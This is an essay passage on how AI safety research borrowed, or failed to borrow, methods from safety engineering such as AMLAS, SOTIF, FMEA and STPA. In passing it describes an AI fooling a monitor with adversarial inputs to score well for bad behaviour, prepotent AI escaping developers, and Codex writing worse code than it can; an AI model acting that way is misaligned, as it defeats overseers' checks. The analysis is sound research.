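The eight organisers of the next SafeAI workshop, held in New York in February 2020, included John McDermid, a York professor who had been publishing on safety cases since the 1990s; a researcher from the defence company Lockheed Martin; and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. In their opening slides, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (*The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, 2020) wrote that the AI safety community "must be voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful".

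dblp's bibliographic listing *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* has 24 papers on a mix of subjects. Going by their titles, three are about safety assurance or engineering strategies, and three are about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or the control of more general AI. Six are about fairness, explanations or fake news. The other twelve are about technical problems such as attacks on face recognition and estimating a network's uncertainty.

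One of the alignment papers introduced SafeLife, a test environment for side effects, the first of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. Another was about when telling the truth is a winning strategy for AIs that debate each other. Both were posters, while two of the assurance papers had their own session, where an alignment researcher could have learned what a safety case was.

Safety engineers also presented work on machine learning at their own meetings. Eleven days after the Honolulu workshop, Allsopp, Smith and colleagues presented *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (2019) at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in Bristol. Researchers at York presented a pattern for such safety arguments at SAFECOMP the same year, using software that diagnoses eye disease as their example. They presented a revised version at SafeAI in 2020 and a paper on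 detecting pedestrians at SAFECOMP later that year.

In the SafeAI version, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, 2020) recommend separating the people who build a model from the people who check it. The checkers collect their own test data, look for rare and difficult cases, and keep the data from the builders until the model is final. Picardi and colleagues also want builders to log every change and the reason for it, because the usual practice of adjusting settings by hand until the results look good is "not acceptable for safety-related systems".

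### AMLAS at a pedestrian crossing

The York group then expanded its process into a full method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages and 17 activities, and each stage ends with part of a safety case. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

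In the scoping stage, the engineers take the whole car's safety requirements from a hazard analysis and decide which ones the learned component has to meet. In this example, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The engineers also consider what else could prevent a collision. If another sensor would catch a missed pedestrian, the requirements on the component can be less strict. They also consider any human who is supposed to take over, but have to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

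The engineers translate "correct position" into measurable safety requirements because the phrase has no meaning for a neural network. The box the network draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The component must place the pedestrian within five pixels of the true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must meet these requirements in all the lighting conditions the car will encounter and whatever the person's pose.

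The figure of 0.93 is only an example, but it shows why a performance requirement is not enough. Suppose it means that the component misses 7% of pedestrians in any one video frame. If misses in different frames were independent, the chance of missing someone three times in a row would be

$$0.07^3 \approx 0.00034,$$

or about 1 in 2,900. But if the component misses people because they are wearing dark coats at night, it will probably miss them in every frame, and the chance stays close to 7%. The requirements on lighting and pose are there to deal with common causes like this.

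**Data.** The engineers next specify what the training and test images must contain. Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. To be accurate in this example, the people who label the images must mark each pedestrian at the point of the body nearest the road. Completeness is harder to achieve. For a component that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, there are

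$$43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856$$

combinations, and some will have no images at all. Hawkins and colleagues accept that, provided the engineers find the gaps and explain why they don't matter.

They also keep Picardi and colleagues' rule that test data must be hidden from developers. A developer who sees a picture the model gets wrong can add it to the training set, and the model will then get that picture right without necessarily improving on similar ones.

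In the learning stage, the developers train several candidate models and record why they chose one. In verification, the checkers test that model on the hidden data or, where possible, prove facts about it mathematically. In deployment, engineers install the model in the car and test the two together, often in a simulator first. They have to show that the car will detect when the model goes wrong and respond safely.

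All of this supports an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, the type of diagram that Weinstock and Goodenough used for their infusion pump. A reviewer who doubts that the car can detect pedestrians at dusk can trace that claim to the lighting requirement, the images taken at dusk and the test results, and would find a gap in the argument if there were no such images.

AMLAS assumes that someone has already worked out the right safety requirements for the car, and Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption in the argument. The method does not help find hazards, so if the hazard analysis overlooks people who cross the road outside a crosswalk, as the woman killed in Tempe did, a team could complete all 17 activities and still produce a dangerous car.

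### Trying the method on a braking system

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues in Sweden applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a system they had built to detect pedestrians and brake automatically. They ran it in a simulator that the car industry uses. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers. They published the software and the complete safety case, so critics can check both.

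Although SMIRK operates only in a very narrow set of conditions, following AMLAS required 34 pieces of evidence and documentation and resulted in a large safety case. Borg and colleagues also found that a simulator is a particularly poor source of negative examples (images of things other than pedestrians), presumably because real streets contain many odd objects that nobody thought to put in the simulator.

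Another of Borg and colleagues' lessons concerned the wrong objective function, which *Concrete Problems* had listed first among the sources of accidents. To choose among candidate models, the Swedish team needed a scoring formula, and the formula had to settle trade-offs, for example between missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily. They warn that everyone on a project has to agree on those trade-offs. The team met the problem while filling in a safety case, and the procedure required them to write down what they had chosen and why.

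Borg and colleagues also describe how the car industry's standards were changing. ISO 26262, the established standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions. But a camera and a neural network can both work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian. The industry therefore developed ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, a kind Leveson had long stressed.

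Under SOTIF, engineers list the risks, look for conditions that could trigger each one, and change the design if the car's response would be unacceptable. They then test the dangerous scenarios they know about and search for unknown ones until they judge that the chance of meeting another is small enough. This gives car engineers a routine for dealing with the unforeseen problems that worried Everitt and colleagues. SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks, so it would be less useful against an AI that was trying to get around its safeguards.

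The York method also covered less of what alignment researchers cared about than its name suggests. Hawkins and colleagues concentrated on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then stays fixed, whereas *Concrete Problems* was largely about reinforcement learning. Nine years after *Concrete Problems*, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning, using a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in unsafe zones.

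### Who cited whom

Nobody seems to have counted how often the papers at the 2020 workshop cited the alignment literature, or how often that literature cited them. The AMLAS guidance gives some idea of how much safety engineers cited alignment work. About two dozen of its 69 references concern system safety, including standards for aircraft software and defence equipment, and most of the rest are about machine learning or medicine.

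Hawkins and colleagues cite one work of alignment research, *Concrete Problems*, for the point that a developer who relies too much on a single measure may get a system that passes its tests but behaves in unintended ways. This concept citation is apt because the point is close to what Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking.

In the other direction, neither *Concrete Problems* nor the survey by Everitt and colleagues cites any work on system safety. The comparison is a little unfair because both came out before AMLAS, but they could have cited earlier work from York, such as a 1997 paper by Tim Kelly and McDermid on reusable patterns for safety cases.

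The survey and the AMLAS guidance both cite Reluplex, a method for proving facts about neural networks. The York reference list includes it twice, apparently by mistake. One overlap between the two literatures was therefore formal verification, a separate field.

The difference between one reference and none is small, and a single document can't represent a community. Still, the safety engineers had at least found the other community's best-known paper.

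### Thirty practitioners try FMEA and STPA

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) examines how people in AI companies respond to safety engineering when it is shown to them. It draws on interviews with 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and none had expertise in safety engineering. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers.

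The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and another five explaining STPA, using a new surgical technique as the example. The practitioners then discussed each method for about ten minutes and imagined applying it to a system they had assessed.

The practitioners liked both FMEA and STPA. They usually brainstormed possible harms, read what they had time for and ran whatever tests suited the project, but they wanted more structure. Some said FMEA resembled exercises they already did. Many liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what they could lose. One manager praised STPA's four questions about unsafe commands as "quadrant logic".

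The researchers also saw difficulties with both methods. An FMEA starts from a list of functions, but one researcher pointed out that a large model's functions are spread through the network with no clear boundaries. STPA needs a diagram of the whole system, and another researcher had found it very hard to get colleagues to draw one. Several wondered how either method could work for a language model that people use for almost anything.

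Their biggest doubts were about their employers. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products and researchers for publishing papers, and a risk assessment could delay both. A product manager said using these methods might require employers to "hire an entirely new type of person into these companies". That is one person's impression, but it fits the counts above.

Rismani and colleagues make clear that these were first impressions, formed in minutes. They found interviewees through their own contacts and by asking each person to suggest others, which probably favoured people who already wanted better risk assessment. The interviewees worked on fairness and similar harms, so their answers are only indirect evidence about alignment researchers. In an earlier study of eight practitioners, Nikolas Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily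 support machine learning.

Rismani and colleagues make a mistake in explaining FMEA, in which engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to deal with first. They write that a higher detection score means a failure is *more* likely to be detected, but on the usual scale it means the failure is less likely to be detected. On their version of the scale, a failure with a severity of 8 and a likelihood of 5 would score 360 if it were easy to notice (9), but only 80 if it were hard to notice (2). They describe their own backgrounds as including machine learning, mechanical engineering, robotics, sociology and cybersecurity, but they don't mention safety engineering.

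They don't think the methods are sufficient. They write that an FMEA or STPA of software that guesses people's gender might make it slightly safer but would not settle whether anyone should build it.

### Dobbe's case for system safety

Roel Dobbe has argued for system safety in AI more persistently than almost anyone else. He came to it from an adjacent field, with a master's degree in systems and control from Delft University of Technology, where he now teaches, and then a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley.

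In his 2022 introduction to Leveson's seven lessons, Dobbe wrote that people working on AI and AI policy had "yet to" absorb them. He used *Concrete Problems* as his example of work that concentrates on the model, its objective and its data, and so says too little about how people use the system. For example, researchers can adjust software that predicts where crimes will happen until its predictions satisfy some measure of fairness. But if the police who use it already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version of the model. An analyst who treats the model as the whole system will miss this loop.

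Dobbe's remedy is a tool of Leveson's called a process model. A controller, whether a person or a program, needs four things to keep a process safe:

- a goal that includes the safety constraints;
- the ability to affect the process;
- the ability to observe its state;
- a model of how the process behaves.

Dobbe applies these to a scandal in which Dutch authorities, partly relying on automated risk profiles, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The authorities had plenty of power to act, but they based decisions on information they should not have used, had no model of how a false accusation affects a family, and had no constraint that would have stopped them. Dobbe argues that including families' finances and health in the model would have exposed the hazard.

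This is easier to say after a disaster than before one. Dobbe describes STPA but does not carry it out, so his chapter's method citations are of the weaker kind. He admits that it would be "naive" to expect the strategies to transfer easily, because AI systems are flexible and can fail in many ways. He also cautions that any such analysis gives power to whoever draws the diagram, and he wants the people at risk to take part.

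Three years later, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) responded to the International AI Safety Report, arguing that its contributors had confused safety with reliability. His response came about a week after the report was published in January 2025. The report was a much more prominent target. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and it had 96 expert contributors and an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies.

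Dobbe gave two examples of how reliability and safety can differ. Face recognition can be extremely reliable and still do great harm when a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. The contributors define an AI system's safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and their definition of a "system" includes models and other components such as an interface, but not the user. Dobbe argued that these definitions make it impossible to analyse either example properly.

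He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because whether software is safe depends on where and how people use it, and a general-purpose model is not designed for one particular use. For safety-critical work, he would often prefer simpler systems built for one purpose.

The premise is sound, and it explains why AMLAS begins with a description of the car and its surroundings. But the conclusion goes too far, because every general-purpose model has at least one specific setting before release, the company that trains and tests it. An engineer could analyse that company as a system and ask, for instance, what would happen if a model got access to the internet during a test, and who would notice. Such hazards are among those alignment researchers worry about most.

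Dobbe also credits the contributors with defining system safety correctly and mentioning the need for it at the start of their chapter on managing risks, though not in the executive summary. He does not say how many of the 96 had trained as safety engineers, and there appears to be no published count for them or for the contributors to the 2026 edition.

Practising safety engineers have also noticed the gap. In 2026 one of them, who has designed safety cases and also campaigns about existential risk from AI, publicly asked why his profession was not involved. He had met serious scepticism from AI organisations that its methods applied. The basic problem seemed familiar to him, since his teams spend much of their time asking how a machine could follow an instruction in the least helpful way possible, which AI researchers call specification gaming.

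But he also blamed his colleagues. He wrote that many safety engineers underestimate how new the alignment problem is and assume that their existing frameworks will apply to it, and that many refuse to accept that AI poses a serious risk.

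## 2018–2023: Accident theory enters AI safety bibliographies

From 2018, while safety engineers were writing about machine learning, a few AI safety researchers began citing accident research by Perrow, Leveson and the sociologists who had studied organisations with unusually few accidents. The researchers borrowed many ideas from this literature but hardly any of its procedures.

### Dietterich on high-reliability organisations

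Thomas Dietterich had worked on machine learning for more than three decades and had been president of AAAI, whose conference hosted the SafeAI workshops. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, a short note with six references, Dietterich (2018) wrote, "Every AI system is deployed by a human organization".

Two of the six are to accident research. He cites Perrow's *Normal Accidents* for the view that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any complex system with enough feedback loops, leaving out tight coupling, which Perrow's theory also requires. He makes more use of a 1999 chapter by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others had studied such organisations on aircraft carriers, in nuclear plants and in the power grid,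 partly in response to Perrow. Dietterich takes five habits from the chapter:

- They expect kinds of failure they have never seen, so they study near misses and treat a long quiet period as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They distrust simple explanations, and hire people whose different training leads them to interpret the same event differently.
- They keep a small group of people who always know what the system is doing.
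- They practise improvising.
- They let whoever has the relevant expertise make the decision, and anyone can halt operations.

Dietterich wants AI systems to support these habits, for example by watching for near misses and by combining diverse models so that one model's error does less damage. He also thinks nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot work in this way. At 15 public events, South Wales Police's face recognition software picked out 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so

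$$\frac{2451}{2451 + 234} \approx 91.3\%$$

of its alarms were wrong. A police force with staff to check every alarm could perhaps cope with that. An officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who may be armed could not.

Dietterich's last suggestion is that AI systems should watch the human team for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and have the power to halt operations. He assumes that stopping is the safe choice, which a safety engineer would probably question. One of the four STPA questions is whether giving a command could create a hazard, and halting a surgical robot in the middle of surgery might.

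He cites Perrow mainly to set up the question, but he borrows a concept from Weick and colleagues. He also mentions Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which reports that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them shot down an Iranian airliner. The debate about autonomous weapons may have led him to this literature, although he doesn't say so.

### Critch and Krueger start from extinction

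In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch, a mathematician at CHAI who had worked at MIRI, and David Krueger, a machine learning researcher in Montreal, started as a safety engineer would, by identifying the loss to prevent. They chose human extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad.

Critch and Krueger then worked backwards to events that could cause it. These involve "prepotent" AI, which would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop. Developers might release such an AI because they failed to coordinate, did not realise how powerful it was, or wrongly believed it shared their goals. It might also get out against their will, or somebody might release it on purpose. Critch and Krueger placed social conditions behind these events, such as development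 races and people's growing dependence on machines. With gates added, this would be the beginning of a fault tree much like Barrett and Baum's.

Critch and Krueger cite no system safety work in their preface or introduction, and the five earlier agendas they name for comparison, including *Concrete Problems*, all come from AI safety. They took one of their better ideas, discussing the possible side effects of each of their 29 research directions, from a campaign about ethics in computing. Brent Hecht and colleagues had complained in 2018 that computer scientists describe only the benefits of their work, like doctors who never write about side effects. Critch and Krueger fairly call their approach a "highly rudimentary methodology", but engineers already had more developed methods.

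Critch and Krueger also warn that a safety technique may work on today's AI but fail on more powerful systems, leaving people with a false sense of security. They treat the question of which techniques will carry over as a source of research problems. One could ask the same question about FMEA or STPA, but in the introduction they mention only techniques for AI.

### Williams and Yampolskiy score a vacuum cleaner and HAL

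Yampolskiy's paper with Fox had "Safety Engineering" in its title but cited no work on system safety. He had clearly read some by 2021. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) has 61 references, ten of them to accident theory or human factors. Robert Williams, like Yampolskiy, was at the University of Louisville.

Their ten sources include two works by Perrow and one each by La Porte, Rasmussen, Vaughan, and Weick and colleagues. The others are Lisanne Bainbridge's article on the ironies of automation, Richard Cook's essay on how complex systems fail, Scott Snook's book on a friendly fire accident, and a 2009 article by Samir Shrivastava and colleagues that tries to reconcile Perrow with the high-reliability researchers.

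Williams and Yampolskiy explain that reconciliation well. Staff gradually depart from written procedures to make their daily work easier, which Snook called practical drift, and the parts of the system come to depend on each other less. Then an emergency suddenly makes the parts depend on each other again, and nobody is ready for it. High-reliability research explains how good organisations resist the drift, and Perrow's theory explains the accident that can follow when they don't.

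Williams and Yampolskiy then try to turn the theory into a procedure. The analyst picks something the AI controls, and rates how tightly it is coupled to other parts and how complex their interactions are. A grid adapted from Shrivastava and colleagues, who built on Perrow, gives the risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
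| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Another grid uses the system's energy and how poorly people understand its technology to estimate the likely damage and how far away the victims might be. The analyst also estimates the worst damage a malicious person could do if they controlled the system, and rates how soon an operator would notice trouble and whether they could correct it. Simple rules turn the ratings into advice. For example, an AI that is hard to correct and that nobody can take offline needs a backup that doesn't use AI.

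They try this on a Roomba vacuum cleaner, HAL 9000 (the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), and Tay (a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to write hate speech). Some of the results are odd. Tay's tweets get a "catastrophic" rating for accident risk, while HAL's control of the ship's life support gets only "high". Life support scores low for potential damage on the energy grid, although Williams and Yampolskiy put the worst case at $10 billion and four lives. The grid works for explosions and crashes, which release energy, but life support can kill people by stopping, which is one of the four kinds of unsafe command in STPA.

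Williams and Yampolskiy's advice can also conflict with the theory. If the accident risk is medium or higher, they recommend adding central control to move the system towards low coupling and simple interactions. But they had explained earlier, following Perrow, that central control tightens coupling, although it simplifies interactions.

For the Roomba, they estimated the worst damage at about $200, from knocked-over furniture or a robot that drives itself into water. They then added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to free her, and admitted that this was more harm than they had thought possible. They write as though it happened after their analysis, but the newspaper report they cite dates from 2015. A hazard analysis that began by asking where people in the room might be and what they might be doing would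 have had a better chance of identifying this danger.

Most of the ten citations are for borrowed concepts. The strongest case for a method citation is Shrivastava and colleagues' article, whose grids Williams and Yampolskiy adapt and apply to named systems. But the grids are for rating risks and don't provide a procedure for finding them. Williams and Yampolskiy describe their approach as looking at "system properties near accidents" rather than root causes, a reasonable summary of what they took from the theory and what they still lacked.

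### Hendrycks and his co-authors

Dan Hendrycks did more than anyone else to bring accident theory to alignment researchers. While finishing a doctorate in machine learning at Berkeley, he wrote a new research agenda with Nicholas Carlini of Google, an expert on attacks against neural networks, and Schulman and Steinhardt, who had both helped write *Concrete Problems*.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual events), monitoring (noticing hazards), alignment (giving systems the right goals) and systemic safety (addressing dangers in the systems' surroundings, such as weak computer security). Five of its 210 references are works on system safety: Dietterich's note, Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a chapter from a book on high-reliability organisations, a manual on FMEA,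 and a 1984 report by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller on aircraft acquisition. Three more are official documents about the Boeing 737 MAX.

Hendrycks probably came to this literature partly through Dietterich. They had written papers together on robustness and anomaly detection, and Dietterich commented on the new agenda, which cites his note on high-reliability organisations.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that "we should not procrastinate on safety engineering". In support, they cite Frola and Miller's estimate that developers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in a project. They also cite Leveson for that sentence, so they may have found the estimate in her book.

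In the next paragraph, however, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that engineers' existing practices will not be enough. They cite the FMEA manual only as an example of methods for electromechanical hardware that did not carry over to software, and they expect software methods to fail in turn on machine learning. Leveson had made a similar criticism of FMEA, but she also developed a replacement. Engineers still use FMEA, together with other methods, on products that contain a lot of software, such as infusion pumps. The citation of the manual is only a mention, but Hendrycks and colleagues use a concept from the high-reliability literature to argue that operators need anomaly detectors with few false alarms, and explanations of what the detectors find.

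Hendrycks's next guide went further into accident theory. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, complained that the literature on existential risk from AI relied on "inchoate hazard analysis". Mantas Mazeika was a machine learning researcher at the University of Illinois. Eight of their 68 references are to system safety:

- three works by Leveson, one of them written with three colleagues;
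- Perrow's *Normal Accidents*;
- La Porte on high-reliability organisations;
- Cook's essay on complex systems;
- Trevor Kletz's 1978 article on chemical plants, "What you don't have, can't leak";
- Frola and Miller's report.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use these mainly to make the valuable point that accidents also have indirect causes, such as a weak safety culture, alarms that operators have learned to ignore, or pressure to launch. Research that addresses such a cause can be worthwhile even if nobody can link it directly to a catastrophe, though AI researchers often ask whether a piece of work prevents a particular failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika adapt one of Leveson's diagrams of controllers to show how these factors connect, but they don't ask which commands in it could be unsafe.

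They also give researchers a simple equation,

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability},$$

in which the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical company can use a less dangerous substance, build its plant far from houses, or give the workers protective clothing. In AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness makes systems less vulnerable. This helps to sort research, but someone still has to find the hazards.

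Hendrycks and Mazeika sometimes group together authors who disagree. They cite Leveson and Perrow for concepts that have let dangerous industries operate "without catastrophes", although Perrow argues in his book that some of those industries cannot avoid serious accidents. They also cite La Porte alongside Leveson and colleagues, who call in their article's title for moving beyond both normal accidents and high-reliability organisations.

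Their treatment of reliability has a similar problem. If something succeeds with probability $p$, it has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

Reliability can be counted in "nines", so 99.99% is four nines. The advice to add nines "to approach ideal safety" is harmless if success means that nobody gets hurt. If success means that the system does what its designers specified, the advice conflicts with Leveson's view that a system can be reliable but unsafe, as the Mars Polar Lander's software was.

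Hendrycks and Mazeika do offer their own procedure, the X-Risk Sheet, and fill it in for five papers. Researchers complete its 15 items about their own work, including which hazards or contributing factors it affects, how it could prevent a large loss of life, and how it might instead speed up dangerous capabilities. The exercise is useful, but most of it concerns how a paper could help prevent a loss, whereas a hazard analysis is a study of how a system could cause one.

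The sheet's instructions also show the influence of Dietterich's note, which Hendrycks and Mazeika don't cite. The instructions describe high-reliability organisations as rotating jobs, practising for surprises, keeping small groups with good situational awareness, and letting operational staff with the right expertise make decisions. Dietterich's note describes all of these practices in similar words.

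By 2023 Hendrycks was running the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and writing for the public. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside made organisational risks one of the four main categories in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They retell Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, where a maintenance tag covered the light that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. They conclude that organisations should focus on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes. Under Perrow's theory, this would be hardest in tightly coupled systems.

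Hendrycks and colleagues mostly use concepts, but they also recommend some engineering practices. They want companies to bear the burden of proof and make a positive argument that a system is safe before they train it. This is close to a safety case, but they don't use that name or explain how to structure the argument and judge whether the evidence is good enough.

| Work | References | System safety | Highest grade |
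|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich, 2018 | 6 | 2 | Concept used |
| Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021 | 61 | 10 | Method carried out, on a generous reading |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 210 | 5, or 8 with the Boeing documents | Concept used |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | 68 | 8 | Concept used |

### Three barriers with a shared cause

Defence in depth shows what can go wrong when a concept travels without its method. Suppose a company has three barriers against a harmful output, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability

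$$0.1^3 = 0.001,$$

or once in a thousand. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from one cause that defeats all three. That cause occurs with probability 0.01, and each barrier also fails separately with probability 0.09. The chance that all three fail is then roughly

$$0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 0.011,$$

about ten times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

If barriers failed independently, a fourth of the same kind would cut the estimated risk from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. With the shared cause, it would cut the risk only from about 0.0107 to 0.0101. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would lower the risk for three barriers to about 0.006. So a company that knows only the Swiss cheese picture will tend to add another barrier when it should be looking for what its existing barriers have in common.

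Reliability engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures with a common cause. IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating beta that involves asking how well the designers have separated the barriers and whether the barriers use different technology. The estimate is rough, but the questions prompt engineers to look for shared power supplies, software and maintenance staff.

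Three of the AI safety papers use the Swiss cheese model, but none recommends looking for common causes of failure. Williams and Yampolskiy describe holes that move until they line up by chance. They cite a paper on explaining the errors of image-captioning software for this description, presumably because of a numbering mistake. Their discussion of practical drift comes closest to describing a common cause, because an organisation that grows careless can weaken every barrier at once, but their procedure has no step for finding such causes.

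In *Unsolved Problems*, Hendrycks and colleagues draw their four research areas as slices of cheese without citing Reason, and they call the picture highly simplified. But they also describe how carefully altered inputs can fool neural networks, a weakness that several slices could share. An attacker could use such inputs to get past a network that detects intruders, and an AI could use them to get a high score for bad behaviour from a network that rates how well its behaviour matches human values. A company that used neural networks both as its monitor and as its source of goals would need to know how often the same trick defeats both.

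Hendrycks and colleagues do better in the 2023 overview, where they ask for "diverse" layers with different strengths and weaknesses, such as safety culture, information security and anomaly detection. Those are less likely to fail together than three neural networks. Elsewhere they warn about correlated failures, but they don't tell companies to look for common causes among the layers. Hendrycks and Mazeika had earlier defined redundancy as "using similar components" to remove single points of failure. Similar components protect against random breakdowns, but they are especially likely to share a design flaw.

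Hendrycks and colleagues use the 737 MAX's two crashes, which killed 346 people, as an example of a company cutting corners to keep up with its competitors. They cite, among other sources, a 2019 NTSB report on the assumptions behind Boeing's safety assessment. A single faulty sensor could make the flight control software push the plane's nose down, and Boeing relied on the pilots to correct it. But the same sensor also set off several cockpit alerts at once, which made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the nose movement without simulating all those alerts. Competition may explain why Boeing hurried, but AI researchers could also have learned from the report what a hazard analysis had missed.

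### Khlaaf's hazard analysis of Codex

In the same years, Heidy Khlaaf, a trained safety engineer, carried out a hazard analysis at OpenAI, where she worked on Codex, a language model that writes code from a description in English. She had a doctorate in program verification and had assessed safety-critical software at Adelard, the London consultancy that Robin Bloomfield co-founded.

Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and colleagues, including Khlaaf, published the main findings in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Khlaaf, Pamela Mishkin and three other OpenAI colleagues set out the approach in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). Its main steps are roughly these:

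1. Describe what the model does, who will use it and what they will use it for.
2. Measure what it can and can't do as the instructions get harder.
3. Identify hazards from its use, including social, political and economic ones.
4. Judge how severe and how likely the harms are, and who would suffer them.
5. Propose safeguards.

The measurement step drew most directly on Khlaaf's training. Ordinary coding tests measure how many exercises a model solves, but an analyst also needs to know what makes it fail. The Codex team built test problems by chaining simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case and then deleting every third character. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. A human programmer who can chain two such operations can usually chain ten, so users might badly overestimate what Codex could handle.

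Khlaaf and her colleagues also listed harder properties that a specification might demand, such as events happening in the right order when several programs run at once, and noninterference (secret information never affects what an outsider can observe). These properties come from formal verification, and few people who hadn't studied it would have thought to rank a language model's instructions this way.

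The 2021 findings cover seven areas. Users, especially beginners, might trust code that looks right but isn't. The model might write worse code than it is capable of, suggest insecure code, such as weak encryption settings, or reproduce stereotypes. The other areas are its effects on programmers' jobs, its energy use and the legal status of its output.

The Swiss cheese picture would not reveal how two of these hazards interact. Codex wrote worse code when the code it was continuing contained subtle bugs. The main safeguard against bad suggestions is a programmer who checks them, but a beginner is more likely to give the model buggy code and less likely to notice bugs in what it returns. The user's inexperience is therefore a common cause of both failures, and a company that multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the risk.

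The safeguards were mostly ordinary: clear documentation, a better user interface, code review, filters on the output, and limits on how customers could use the model. But because they follow from the hazards, people can debate whether they are enough. Khlaaf's experience also mattered for judging severity, because traditional scales rank deaths, injuries and damage to equipment, and an analyst who applied them mechanically could not rate a biased program or a lost job.

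This counts as a method carried out on a named system. However, the 2021 paper reports only key findings, so an outsider can't trace every hazard to its causes and safeguards, as Borg and colleagues' readers can for their braking system. On risk factors, the paper cites an article in which Leveson criticises the standard matrix of severity and likelihood. The article is more specialised than the books most AI researchers cite, which suggests that an author already knew the field.

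Other AI safety researchers cite the Codex paper for different reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it in *Unsolved Problems* for the finding that models sometimes give worse answers than they could, and again as evidence of progress in writing code. They don't mention its hazard analysis, although the finding about worse answers comes from that part. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite it only as an example of what AI can do.

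### What a research agenda can use

It would be unfair to expect all of these papers to contain an analysis like Khlaaf's. OpenAI had a particular model to analyse, with a known interface and expected users. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote one paper for machine learning researchers choosing a topic and the 2023 overview for a general audience. Neither paper examined a particular system, so a fault tree would have been little use to its readers.

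Concepts can also help before anyone has a procedure for applying them. A student who has read Hendrycks and Mazeika knows that safety culture affects accidents and that looking for a single root cause can mislead. Someone who has read Dietterich will ask who is operating an AI system as well as how accurate it is. Neither idea was common in AI safety in 2016, and people who hold them are more likely to see the point of a hazard analysis when somebody proposes one.

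That justification is weaker for defence in depth, because the concept gives companies practical advice that can be wrong when given without the method. Any of the papers could have included a sentence telling readers to check what their barriers have in common. The justification also weakened over time, because by 2023 companies were selling language models to the public, and researchers who wanted to try an established procedure no longer had to invent a system or borrow one from a film.

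## 2020–2026: What citation studies of AI safety measured

Eleven works on AI safety from 2001 to 2022 contain 915 references between them, and 30 of those are to system safety.

| Year | Work | Authors' training | References | System safety | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* | Self-taught | 20 | 0 | None |
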